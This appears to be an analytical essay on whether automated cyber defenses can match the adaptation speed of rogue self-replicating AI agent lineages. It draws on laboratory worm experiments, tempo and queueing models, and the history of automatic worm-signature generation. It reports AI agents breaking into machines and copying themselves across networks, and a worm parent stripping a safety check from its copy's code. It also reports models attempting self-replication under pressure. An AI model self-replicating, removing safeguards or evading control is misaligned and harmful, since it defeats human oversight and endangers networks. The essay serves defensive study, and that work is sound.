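# Whether automated AI defenses can match the adaptation tempo of rogue AI lineages

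## What a defense must do to keep up with a rogue AI lineage

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a computer, such as running commands, reading files or writing code. An agent can copy itself to another machine and start the copy, which can then do the same. Worms, which are programs that spread this way, have existed for decades. Unlike older worms, an AI agent can work out an attack for the specific machine it is targeting and change its own code or instructions before copying itself again.

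A rogue AI lineage is a line of AI agents that copy themselves, pass on changes to their copies, and run outside any human's control. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) uses "lineage", a term from biology, for any group of agents linked by descent, including copies that a developer has authorized. The ability to form a rogue lineage has an older name, autonomous replication and adaptation, which *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control. RepliBench, a set of tests built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides this ability into four tasks: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), getting the copy running on another computer, and staying there for a long time.

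So far the demonstrations come from contained test networks. Zhou and Freeman, of the AI developer Anthropic, think that small models may be months away from doing this on cheap household devices, though perhaps with a population that takes days to double.

Defenders use AI to write detection rules, sort alerts, repair software and find the servers that attackers rent. Whether that makes them fast enough depends on how quickly a lineage changes, which is different from how quickly it multiplies.

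### Copying and adaptation

If a signature, meaning a pattern that identifies known malicious code or traffic, blocks one copy of a rogue AI, it blocks every identical copy. A lineage adapts when it produces a variant that defeats the current countermeasure. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adaptive worms from earlier ones by their attack code. WannaCry, the worm that disrupted Britain's health service in 2017, could exploit only a fixed set of flaws, like every worm before it, so patching those flaws was enough to stop the spread. The paper's prototype writes an attack for each target, so when one flaw is patched it can look for another.

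Malware that runs on several kinds of chip is not new. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, points out that Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers, already did so in 2016. But people had to adapt the malware to each new kind of chip, at minimum by recompiling it. Bailey thinks AI could automate that work, but he does not think Anthropic's experiments showed this convincingly.

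A lineage can also change without any agent planning it. If copies differ, a countermeasure removes the ones it detects and leaves the ones that evade it, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that evasive copies will therefore take over. Cadotte compares this effect to that of antimicrobial drugs, which kill susceptible germs and leave resistant strains to cause later infections.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model adaptation time, the number of generations a population needs to recover most of its lost growth after its environment suddenly changes. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if almost no individual starts with the right behavior. When individuals learn and pass on what they learn, recovery no longer depends on the few that started with that behavior. Agents that also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best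 adapt fastest, provided they learn well enough.

Two of their results favor the defender. First, trying more variants brings diminishing returns. In the most favorable case, the gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants, so trying a hundred instead of ten only doubles it. On hard problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. Second, agents that test variants against the wrong target get better at the wrong thing. By that logic, a lineage that tests against an outdated copy of a detector would get better at evading a version that is no longer in use.

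Defenders need to know, in hours, a lineage's adaptation time, which is how long it takes to produce a variant that defeats the current countermeasure. This depends on both the number of generations and the length of each.

### One invented incident

Suppose a hospital group runs two thousand computers, and at nine on a Tuesday morning a new variant enters through a flaw in its file-transfer server. An hour later, a network sensor detects the intrusion and raises an alert, because the server has sent several gigabytes, about the size of a small model's weights, to a workstation in radiology.

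An analyst now has to triage the alert, which means establishing whether it is real and how urgent it is. It may be a false alarm, since backups also move gigabytes of data. She finds an unfamiliar program on the workstation and calls the duty manager, who must decide whether to cut radiology off from the network while patients are waiting. He agrees at 1 p.m., by which time triage and the decision together have taken three hours.

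Remediation takes the remaining 20 hours. The team contains the outbreak by disconnecting the affected machines and changing the stolen passwords. It tests the vendor's patch overnight on a spare server before installing it. It also asks a hosting company abroad to switch off the rented machine the intrusion came from. This takedown happens at nine on Wednesday. The whole sequence, from detection through triage, decision and containment to patching and takedown, is called the countermeasure cycle, and here it lasts 24 hours.

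AI already helps with much of this work. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists triaging monitoring data, analyzing compiled programs and writing patches among the jobs of AI agents in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's systems and respond to alerts. In a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI found 77 percent of the planted flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 percent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff used a language model to reconstruct events from the logs in hours instead of days. However, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that there is no comparable human-paced baseline and no common measure of how fast attack and defense move.

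Automation helps less with the decision and the takedown. Software can draft the request to the hosting company, but the company has to act on it. The hospital could cut the decision time to almost nothing by approving a response in advance, such as letting software disconnect any workstation that receives a file of weights. It would then have to accept false positives, harmless events that a defense treats as hostile, and some of these would disconnect a workstation in the middle of a scan.

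### The simplest tempo model

Let a new variant appear every A hours, where A is the adaptation time, and let each countermeasure arrive C hours after the variant it answers. The lineage then has a working variant for the first C hours of every A, and if C is longer than A the next variant arrives before the defender has dealt with the last. So

exposed share of time = the smaller of 1 and C/A.

If C is 24 hours, the hospital is exposed a third of the time to a lineage that adapts every three days, and all of the time to one that adapts daily. Adapting more than once a day can't increase the exposure time any further, but it does increase the number of unanswered variants. When A is 12 hours, there are two at any moment.

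Now make parts of the cycle faster.

| Change to the cycle | C, in hours | Exposed share if A = 48 | Exposed share if A = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 50% | 100% |
| Detection ten times faster | 23.1 | 48% | 100% |
| Remediation ten times faster | 6 | 12.5% | 50% |
| All stages ten times faster | 2.4 | 5% | 20% |

Making detection ten times faster, from one hour to six minutes, saves only 54 minutes. The length of the response cycle depends mostly on its slowest stage, which can change. Once remediation takes two hours, the three hours of triage and decision make up half the cycle.

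Growth makes delay and incomplete cleaning more damaging. A population that doubles every 6 hours grows twofold in 6 hours and 16-fold in 24. *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026) reports that when an internet provider quarantined customers infected with Mirai, 92 percent of the infections were gone within 14 days, against 74 percent where customers got no notice. Clearing 92 percent is a good result by the standards of the field, but the surviving 8 percent could restore the old population without adapting, in fewer than four doublings. That would take about 22 hours if the population doubles every six hours, or 11 days if it doubles every three days.

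Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, put growth and bottlenecks into one model. Software flaws appear at random; the defender discovers each after some delay and puts it in a queue for patching, while attackers gather around it and draw in others. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' net growth rate is lower than the defender's discovery rate and also lower than the effective patching rate, which is patching speed minus the arrival rate of new flaws. In their starting example the attackers grow at 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and effective patching at 0.20, and a flaw suffers 34 exploits on average before the patch. Then they double the AI-driven capabilities of both sides. Patching leaps to 1.20 and discovery reaches only 0.50, but attacker growth reaches 0.55, and the average has no upper bound. (Most flaws would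 still see modest numbers. A few that stay undiscovered for very long drag the average to infinity.)

The example's result depends on attackers abandoning a flaw at the old rate, which is why doubling their recruitment nearly quadruples their net growth. If every rate in the model doubled, there would again be 34 exploits per flaw, but they would happen twice as fast. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) measures this effect in an earlier model of the same kind. When AI speeds up both sides fourfold, exploits per unit of time also rise fourfold, from 2.06 to 8.24. When it speeds up only the attackers, they rise to 13.23. A defense that keeps pace therefore does better than one that falls behind, but the damage per day still increases.

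### What the model leaves out

Some defenses need no update. If the hospital's network never lets the file-transfer server open a connection to radiology, the variant can't get from that server to radiology directly, however good it is at exploiting file-transfer servers. Guan and colleagues recommend wider use of isolation and of "zero trust", under which a machine must prove its right to each connection even inside the network. In the formula, such barriers may increase A from hours to months, but they don't change C. It is unclear how well they would hold, because the test network of Guan and colleagues ran no defensive software and every machine in it had at least one exploitable flaw.

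Several lineages at once are harder to defend against than one, even for a defender who can work on all of them in parallel. With C at 6 hours and A at 48, a single lineage has a working variant an eighth of the time. If five lineages adapt independently, the hospital is exposed to at least one of them 49 percent of the time. Cadotte proves that two lineages that would each die out alone can grow together if each raises the other's rate of reproduction. Cadotte also proves that a population that either of two controls would eliminate alone can double every generation when the defender alternates between them. These are mathematical constructions, and nobody has observed either effect in real agents, but the second should worry anyone who plans to rotate countermeasures quickly.

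Haste also produces errors. Suppose the hospital skips the overnight test and halves its cycle to 12 hours, but half of its untested fixes fail and have to be redone. It then needs two attempts on average, which brings the cycle back to 24 hours. A patch that crashes can also take down the hospital's systems, whereas an attacker whose code crashes can try another machine. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists the need for reliability among the disadvantages of defense, along with heavier bureaucracy.

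### Three positions

On one view, defenders can close the gap by using AI themselves. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, argues that the remedy is "to let the defender operate at the adversary's tempo". Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that people may have to release their own agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells. In Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron imagine a "self-healing network", in which an organization's AI finds and repairs flaws without waiting for the vendor. They call this speculation, and they ask who would be responsible for a patch that the vendor never approved.

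On a second view, faster tools may not make the whole defense much faster, because AI speeds up the stages that were not the bottleneck. The delay moves to whatever still needs a person's judgment or an outsider's cooperation. Lohn's point about bureaucracy supports this view. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a related worry that when discovery, response and counter-response all run automatically, defenders have less time to understand an incident before its consequences spread. Authorizing actions in advance could reduce the delay, but it works only as well as the judgment that people exercised beforehand.

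The third position is that racing is the wrong aim, because prevention does not depend on speed. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) cites a 263 percent rise between 2020 and 2025 in flaws submitted to the US National Vulnerability Database, and calls it increasingly unrealistic to expect shorter patching times to turn the tide. It recommends defense in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that no single failure is fatal. The paper is itself about automating defense, so it objects to relying on quick patches, not to automation. But somebody has to install preventive measures beforehand, including on cheap devices whose makers stopped sending updates long ago. If a variant does get past a barrier, the barrier needs repair, and C matters again.

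These views disagree about facts that can be checked: how short A is, which stage of the cycle is slowest once AI has sped up the others, and how often a defense fixed in advance decides the outcome. Ten cases bear on them. Laboratory tests of self-copying agents give the best available estimates of A. The worms of 2001 to 2008 prompted the first attempts to generate signatures automatically, and malware classifiers show what happens to a trained detector as its targets change. AI assistants in security operations centers test triage, automated patching tests repair, and the operations against the criminal networks Emotet and Lumma Stealer test takedown. Outages at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare show the harm that haste can do. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the contests between attacking and defending machines test the whole cycle. An exercise at the research organization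 RAND examines the duty manager's problem of who may give the order when there is no time to ask, but at a much larger scale.

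## How fast self-copying AI agents have spread and adapted in laboratory tests

In laboratory tests in 2026, one generation of self-copying agents lasted from 54 minutes to about a day and a half. The tests give less evidence about how many generations a lineage needs to defeat a countermeasure, because the agents in the two main experiments never faced a defender.

Earlier tests scored the separate steps of self-copying. When Black and colleagues ran the 201 RepliBench tasks on five advanced models in 2025, none could carry out the whole process, though the models were improving at parts of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a more than 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 families of tasks. The same year, Pan and colleagues got an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, to copy itself to a second machine in 70 percent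 of trials, but they had given it access to that machine. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that these tests left open whether an agent could break into a machine, copy itself there, and have the copy do the same. Their group, Palisade Research, published a test of this in May 2026, and Guan and colleagues published theirs in June.

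### Half a network in five days

Guan and colleagues released their worm from one machine onto a closed network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They ran the test 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-center GPU.

On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70 percent) and started copies of itself on 20.4 of them (62 percent of the network). The paper also reports that the worm broke into 73.8 percent of the network, but that figure divides 23.1 by the 31.3 flaws the worm had identified, rather than by the 33 machines. If each step away from the starting machine counts as a generation, the deepest copies were 5.1 generations down on average, and seven in two of the runs. The worm took about five days to reach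 half the network.

The worm's population grew roughly linearly, then slowed as only the difficult machines remained, although a population in which every copy makes more copies should grow exponentially. Limited computing power is one likely reason it didn't. All 15 runs shared 30 GPUs, which left each run with about ten simultaneous requests to the model, however many copies existed. Guan and colleagues warn that their timings may be optimistic for an attacker who starts with a single GPU. Later in a run, however, sharing GPUs may have slowed the worm, because new copies added no computing power. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the worm set up a copy with its own working model in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

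Guan and colleagues report that 44 percent of the worm's attempts to break into machines succeeded. About two thirds of the failures came from errors in the attack code, after the worm had identified the right flaw. The 15 runs made nearly 1,000 attempts in total, or about one every two and a half hours in each run. The worm broke into one machine on the first attempt every time, but failed in 53 of 54 attempts on another.

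### Three hops in under three hours

Air and colleagues set a narrower task, in which an agent had to break into one deliberately vulnerable server, copy a language model and the software that runs it onto that server, and get the copy to answer questions. The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models copied a Qwen model because they have no access to their own weights.

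| Model | Working copies, out of runs without a refusal | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
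| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude models went from 6 to 81 percent in nine months. Among the open-weight models, the newest small one beat an older model more than four times its size. That matters for containment because a smaller model can run on more machines.

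For the timed run, Air and colleagues started the 27-billion-parameter model on a rented machine in Canada and gave it one instruction. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself. The US copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. Each machine had a different flaw, and nobody intervened. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each. Crossing four jurisdictions would also complicate a takedown.

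This single successful run shows how fast a chain can go when nothing fails. On the first server, the same model succeeded a third of the time. If that rate held on every hop, an unbroken chain of three would happen about once in 27 tries. If failed attempts also took as long as successful ones, the expected time per hop would be about 2.7 hours. In a longer series of tests with the largest Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent on the first hop to 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. Those hops used different flaws, so the decline does not prove that copies of copies perform worse.

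### Why one experiment ran so much faster

Guan and colleagues' worm took about 33 hours per generation (5.1 generations in seven days), some 37 times as long as a hop in the Palisade chain. Copying time can't explain the difference, because Guan's worm had much less to copy in its main runs. Its copies moved only the agent program and sent their queries to the shared GPUs, while Palisade's agents moved a whole model to every machine.

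Before it could copy itself, the worm spent its time finding the machines on the network, choosing one, and working out which of its services had a weakness. To get into some machines, it needed a password that it had to find on another machine. It made hundreds of calls to the model for each target. Air and colleagues, by contrast, told their agent where the next server was. Every server had one easy flaw, and a successful break-in exposed the login details needed to take it over.

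The two figures also measure different things. The 33 hours include every failed attempt and every wait for a shared GPU, whereas the 54 minutes come from a successful chain on machines that each had their own GPU. Guan and colleagues expect their worm to spread faster as chips and models improve. Real networks would slow it down, because most machines would not have an easily exploited flaw and some would run defensive software.

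### What counted as adaptation

Both papers describe their agents as adaptive. When an agent succeeds where an earlier one failed, it may have made a fresh attempt with the same abilities, used information published since its model was trained, or inherited a useful change from its parent. Of these, only inherited changes build up within the lineage.

**Fresh attempts** account for most of what the two experiments showed. When one copy of the worm gave up on a machine, another could start again with a new line of reasoning. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, then the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

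1 − (1 − s)^k.

When s, the success rate per attempt, is 44 percent, three attempts give an 82 percent chance of at least one success. For the machine that was compromised once in 54 attempts, a 50 percent chance would take about 37 attempts. The worm doesn't have to change to benefit from repeated attempts, but they don't help if a countermeasure reduces s to zero.

Palisade's agents likewise met a new flaw at each hop and worked out how to exploit it using the model they started with. Their copies also differed in how they transferred files and arranged them on the new machine. Air and colleagues think this variety would make detection harder. But each copy improvised its own arrangement, so the variety came from the model and did not accumulate over successive copies.

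Neither experiment tested whether an agent could find another way into a machine patched during the run, which is the case that matters most to a defender who relies on patches. The worm built by Guan and colleagues did use different flaws on different machines.

**New public information** also extended the worm's reach. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, and the worm took full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, a single public document brought the success rate to 70 percent. The experiment shows that a lineage can use a new flaw without retraining its model. It does not show that the worm could find the right advisory by itself, because the network had no real internet connection and the researchers had put the documents in the worm's library. The set of flaws a lineage can exploit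 can grow as fast as people publish information about them, so the race between patches and exploits, which a later section covers, is part of A.

The evidence is thinnest for inherited change. In Palisade's chain, every copy received the same weights and the same original instruction, so there was no inherited change. Guan and colleagues did not ask their worm to improve itself, but it sometimes edited its own code. Several times, a new copy shut down at once because a safety check wrongly flagged it as running outside the laboratory. The parent removed the check from the copy's code and restarted it successfully. The copy inherited a useful change, but the researchers did not test whether later generations did better than earlier ones.

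In one run of the same project, the researchers accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The copies found the file, shared the passwords, and spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the agents by hand but missed one that still had the passwords, and it started a second wave. They left this run out of their results. It suggests to defenders that removing most of a population may not remove the information its members shared.

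Anthropic has come closest to measuring inherited adaptation. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, copies of a small Qwen model with 9 billion parameters read notes left by their predecessors, and their success rate rose from 45 to 84 percent by the fifth generation. The model itself stayed the same throughout. However, getting better at a fixed task is easier than defeating a countermeasure that someone keeps updating. Anthropic also simplified the tests in which stronger models replicated from start to finish by removing some security steps, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

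### How many generations adaptation takes

Lo and Zhao put numbers on how many generations inherited notes and self-made variants can save. In their model each individual chooses between two actions, and in every generation the environment rewards only one of them. Those who chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage whose members all choose alike will eventually die out, so the best strategy is to split: if the first action pays off with probability p, a fraction p of the lineage should choose it. A lineage that sends a fraction f instead loses growth, measured as the expected logarithm of the growth factor, equal to

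p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

If p suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6, a lineage that still splits in the old way loses 0.081 per generation, so a lineage with the right split grows about 8 percent faster. Lo and Zhao ask how many generations the whole population takes to recover 99 percent of the loss.

Selection alone takes about 145 generations. This assumes that one individual in 10,000 already has the right split. With an advantage of 8 percent, that minority needs about 114 generations to equal the rest of the population in number. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between a generation's behavior and the best behavior, so the gap has to shrink to a tenth of its original size. If inherited learning also lets each generation close a tenth of the remaining gap, that takes 22 generations.

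Suppose agents direct their own change, and each generation also produces a variant of itself before learning. If that variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half, the gap shrinks by about a third per generation and recovery takes 6.2 generations. With ten variants per generation, recovery takes 3.9 generations.

Multiplying these numbers by the generation lengths from the two experiments gives a rough idea of A:

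| How the lineage adapts | Generations | If a generation takes 54 minutes | If a generation takes 33 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among existing variants | 145 | 5.4 days | 199 days |
| Inherited learning | 22 | 20 hours | 30 days |
| Inherited learning and one self-made variant per generation | 6.2 | 5.5 hours | 8.5 days |

A lineage with 54-minute generations and inherited learning would always have a working variant against the hypothetical hospital's 24-hour countermeasure cycle. With 33-hour generations, the hospital would be exposed only 12 percent of the time, even if the lineage adapted in the fastest way. The results range from hours to more than half a year, and they depend about as much on how a lineage adapts as on how fast it copies.

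Lo and Zhao chose the parameters behind these figures to make the comparison clear and did not fit them to any AI system. In this example their ranking holds only if learning closes more than 7.8 percent of the gap per generation. They also assume that every variant moves in the right direction and that an evaluator correctly picks the best one. A lineage facing a defender would have to achieve both itself. Its copies would learn at once whether an attempt to break into a machine had worked, but when a defender deletes a copy, there may be no record of how the defender detected it.

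The model also leaves out mutation, so its figure of 145 generations applies only to selection among variants that already exist. Adaptation by random mutation could be faster or slower. Mutation would let a population adapt even if no member started with the right behavior, but most random changes do no good, whereas an agent that understands why its last attempt failed can concentrate on changes likely to help. That is the main reason to expect directed change to outpace mutation, though Lo and Zhao assume the right direction in their model and don't derive it.

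Testing variants also takes time. If a lineage can test them in parallel, each generation need not take longer. On a few stolen GPUs, it would have to test them one after another, and the longer generations could cancel out the time saved by needing fewer of them.

### Lineages outside the laboratory

In both main experiments, people told the agents to spread. Air and colleagues cite Britain's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured capability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. But the Palisade paper also cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that more than half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of computers. Outside experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*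 were more worried about criminals using such agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

Model size is another obstacle. The largest Qwen model in the Palisade tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, and a transfer that large is conspicuous on a monitored network. The receiving machine also needs a suitable GPU, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the lab is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model.

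Zhou and Freeman studied cheap household devices because a lineage living on them would avoid this bottleneck. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they did them in sequence. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman's estimate of "months" assumes that small models keep improving at their historical rate, which would bring them to that level by the end of 2026.

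By the end of October 2026, no public report had described a self-sustaining rogue lineage outside a laboratory, and Engadget still treated self-replicating AI as a future development. It is less certain whether one appeared in November or December. A lack of reports would also be weak evidence against a small population, particularly on household devices that nobody monitors. Even in companies, the median intrusion went undetected for ten days, according to a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues quote.

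## Automatic signature writing against internet worms, 2001 to 2008

The self-copying agents in the laboratory tests took between 54 minutes and a day and a half per generation. The worms of the early 2000s spread far faster but hardly changed, so one good signature would block nearly every copy of a worm. Defenders had to produce that signature before the worm reached too many machines. From 2003 researchers built programs that wrote signatures without human help, and by 2006 they had found ways for a worm to mislead those programs.

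### Slammer's ten minutes

Slammer, also called Sapphire, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its growth from the traffic that reached monitored networks. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds.

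The number of infected machines doubled about seven times a minute. At that rate, one infected machine would have become roughly 130 after one minute and 18,000 after two, and the worm would have reached all of the 75,000 or so vulnerable machines after two minutes and 18 seconds.

The worm fell behind that schedule because it ran short of bandwidth. After about three minutes, its copies were sending 55 million scans (attempts to infect a randomly chosen address) per second, about what 14,000 machines would send at the early average of 4,000 each. Many links were full, so new copies mostly competed with existing ones for bandwidth. Growth slowed, and the worm took about ten minutes to infect 90 percent of the vulnerable machines.

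Code Red infected some 360,000 web servers in July 2001, doubling every 37 minutes. It had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. Slammer's entire attack fit into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet link allowed.

Administrators reacted quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the port that Slammer used. This relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. To stop it at 1 percent of the vulnerable machines, a defense would have had to act about 80 seconds after the first infection. Slammer was also easy to filter, since few legitimate programs needed that port across the internet. A worm that attacked web servers would have forced administrators to choose between letting it through and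 blocking web traffic.

The Slammer worm carried no destructive code, but it disrupted emergency-call data terminals in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's ATM network (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *Inside the Slammer Worm*). Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw six months earlier.

### How fast containment had to be

Shortly before Slammer, some of the same researchers had calculated how quickly a defense would have to respond to such worms. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, borrowed an epidemic model in which the infected share i of the vulnerable machines grows as

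di/dt = βi(1 − i), where β = rN/2³².

Here r is the number of addresses each infected machine scans per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² is the number of possible internet addresses, about 4.3 billion. While i is small, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/β seconds. With Slammer's 4,000 scans per second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5.

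In simulations of a worm like Code Red, with 10 scans per second and 360,000 vulnerable machines, a defense could block the addresses of machines it knew to be infected or block all traffic that matched the worm's signature. Blocking addresses worked only if the defense reacted within 20 minutes of each infection. An infected machine needs 1/β seconds, or about 20 minutes, to find its next victim, so a defense that reacts sooner leaves each infected machine with less than one successor on average, and the outbreak dies out. A signature blocks every copy of the worm, so it needs to arrive only once. It could take two hours to arrive and still hold the worm to 1 percent of the vulnerable machines after a day.

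Faster worms shortened both deadlines. To hold infections to 10 percent at 100 scans per second, the defense had 3 minutes to block an address and 18 minutes to distribute a signature. (Another passage of the paper gives the same 18 minutes for a limit of 1 percent.) At 1,000 scans per second, a signature had to arrive within 2 minutes. People could not meet such deadlines, since most administrators took 16 days to fix the flaw after Code Red.

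These deadlines assume that every machine on the internet has the filter. When the researchers placed filters only at the 100 largest networks, which carried 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, a worm making 100 scans per second still infected at least 18 percent of the vulnerable machines within a day, even if the filters reacted in under a second. About 1.1 percent of the paths between individual vulnerable machines remained open. A worm confined to those paths would spread at roughly 1.1 percent of its normal speed, doubling about every two hours, or eleven times in a day.

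Filter placement also mattered. Filters at half of all customer networks, more than 5,000 of them, could not hold infection by a worm as slow as Code Red to 10 percent. Coverage therefore matters as well as C for a defender facing a rogue lineage, because the lineage can keep growing through even a few paths that a fast countermeasure leaves open.

### Programs that wrote signatures

In 2004, security staff still wrote signatures by hand. They isolated a copy of the worm, searched its code for parts that stayed the same, and checked that those parts didn't occur in harmless traffic. This took hours or days.

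Two systems published that year automated the work by relying on the way worms spread. A worm sends the same content from many machines to many others, which is rare in ordinary traffic. Autograph, which Kim and Karp (2004), in *Autograph*, presented, used this in four steps:

1. It flagged any outside address that had tried and failed to connect to several machines on the local network, since a worm guessing at addresses often hits ones that nobody uses. Every later successful connection from a flagged address went into a pool of suspicious traffic.
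2. It cut the contents of each suspicious connection into blocks. A particular short pattern in the data marked the end of each block. If a worm's author inserted a byte, this usually changed only the block around it and left the others intact. With blocks of fixed length, one extra byte would have shifted all the later ones.
3. It counted how many suspicious connections contained each block and discarded blocks that came from only one sender, which usually turned out to be a faulty machine.
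4. It made the most common block a signature, removed the connections that the block matched, and repeated the process until the signatures covered a chosen share of the pool.

Kim and Karp tested Autograph on a day of web traffic from a research institute in Berkeley, in which 1,396 of about 102,000 connections came from worms. When the signatures had to cover between 90 and 94.8 percent of the suspicious pool, Autograph caught every worm connection and flagged no harmless ones. Above about 95 percent, it began to make signatures from harmless traffic, because about 5 percent of the pool was harmless. The test was lenient because Autograph was graded on the same day's traffic it had learned from. Kim and Karp also warn that the best coverage requirement would differ between networks.

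The Autograph paper measured speed in a simulated outbreak of a worm like Code Red. Autograph needs several copies of a worm to identify what they have in common, so the table shows how long it took to collect five copies.

| Monitors | Time to collect five copies | Vulnerable machines already infected |
|---|---|---|
| One (typical case) | more than 150 minutes | more than 25% |
| 63, the first to collect five | about 66 minutes | less than 1% |
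| 63 that share the addresses they flag | about 25 minutes | less than 1% |

The 63 monitors sat in only 1 percent of the networks that had vulnerable machines. Cooperation between networks therefore saved more time than any improvement to the algorithm could have. But 25 minutes would have been far too slow for Slammer. These results also came from the most sensitive setting, which flagged an address after one failed connection. With a stricter setting, even the monitor with the most copies had only four after almost three hours. In a test that mixed the simulated worm with real background traffic, an intermediate setting produced a correct signature before 2 percent of the vulnerable machines were infected, and it produced no signatures that blocked harmless traffic.

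EarlyBird, the other system, counted strings in all traffic without first looking for suspicious senders, and picked out those that were both frequent and spread across many senders and receivers. Singh, Estan and colleagues ran it for eight months on part of the University of California, San Diego network (*Automated Worm Fingerprinting*, 2004). EarlyBird generated signatures for every worm known to be active there. It also found the worms Blaster, MyDoom and Kibuv.B before anyone had publicly disclosed them, and hours or days before public signatures existed.

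This is stronger evidence than Autograph's simulations, because the traffic was live and the worms were new. Singh and colleagues report relatively few false positives, mostly from spam and a Windows networking protocol, and they could exempt both. EarlyBird also covered worms that Autograph could not. Autograph analyzed only connections that begin with an exchange of replies, so it would have missed Slammer. It would also have missed email worms, because they don't guess at addresses.

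### Worms that mislead the learner

Both systems needed some stretch of the worm to stay the same from copy to copy. A polymorphic worm rewrites or encrypts itself differently for each victim, so its copies share only short fragments. Kim and Karp tested an artificial version of Code Red II that randomized everything except the opening web request and a 56-byte sequence that triggered the flaw. Autograph could still find a signature if it used short blocks, but short blocks are more likely to match harmless traffic.

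Polygraph, which Newsome and colleagues presented in 2005, built signatures from several fragments. An exploit has to follow the rules of the protocol it abuses and usually has to supply a particular memory address, so several short sequences tend to survive any rewriting. One such fragment is weak evidence, but several together are much stronger. In 1,000 random bytes, the chance of finding a given two-byte sequence is about 1.5 percent, compared with 0.02 percent for two given sequences and 0.0004 percent for three. Real traffic isn't random, so the true gain is smaller. Polygraph could require all the fragments, require them in a fixed order, or add up a score for each. In its developers' tests on polymorphic worms, it had low rates of both missed worms and false positives.

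Until then, no worm had been designed to fool a signature learner. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, pointed out that worm authors had no reason to try, because no automatic system was yet in wide use, and that the early successes came against opponents who did not adapt. They then examined what would happen once worm authors had a reason. Because the attacker writes the worm, the attacker also writes the samples the defense learns from.

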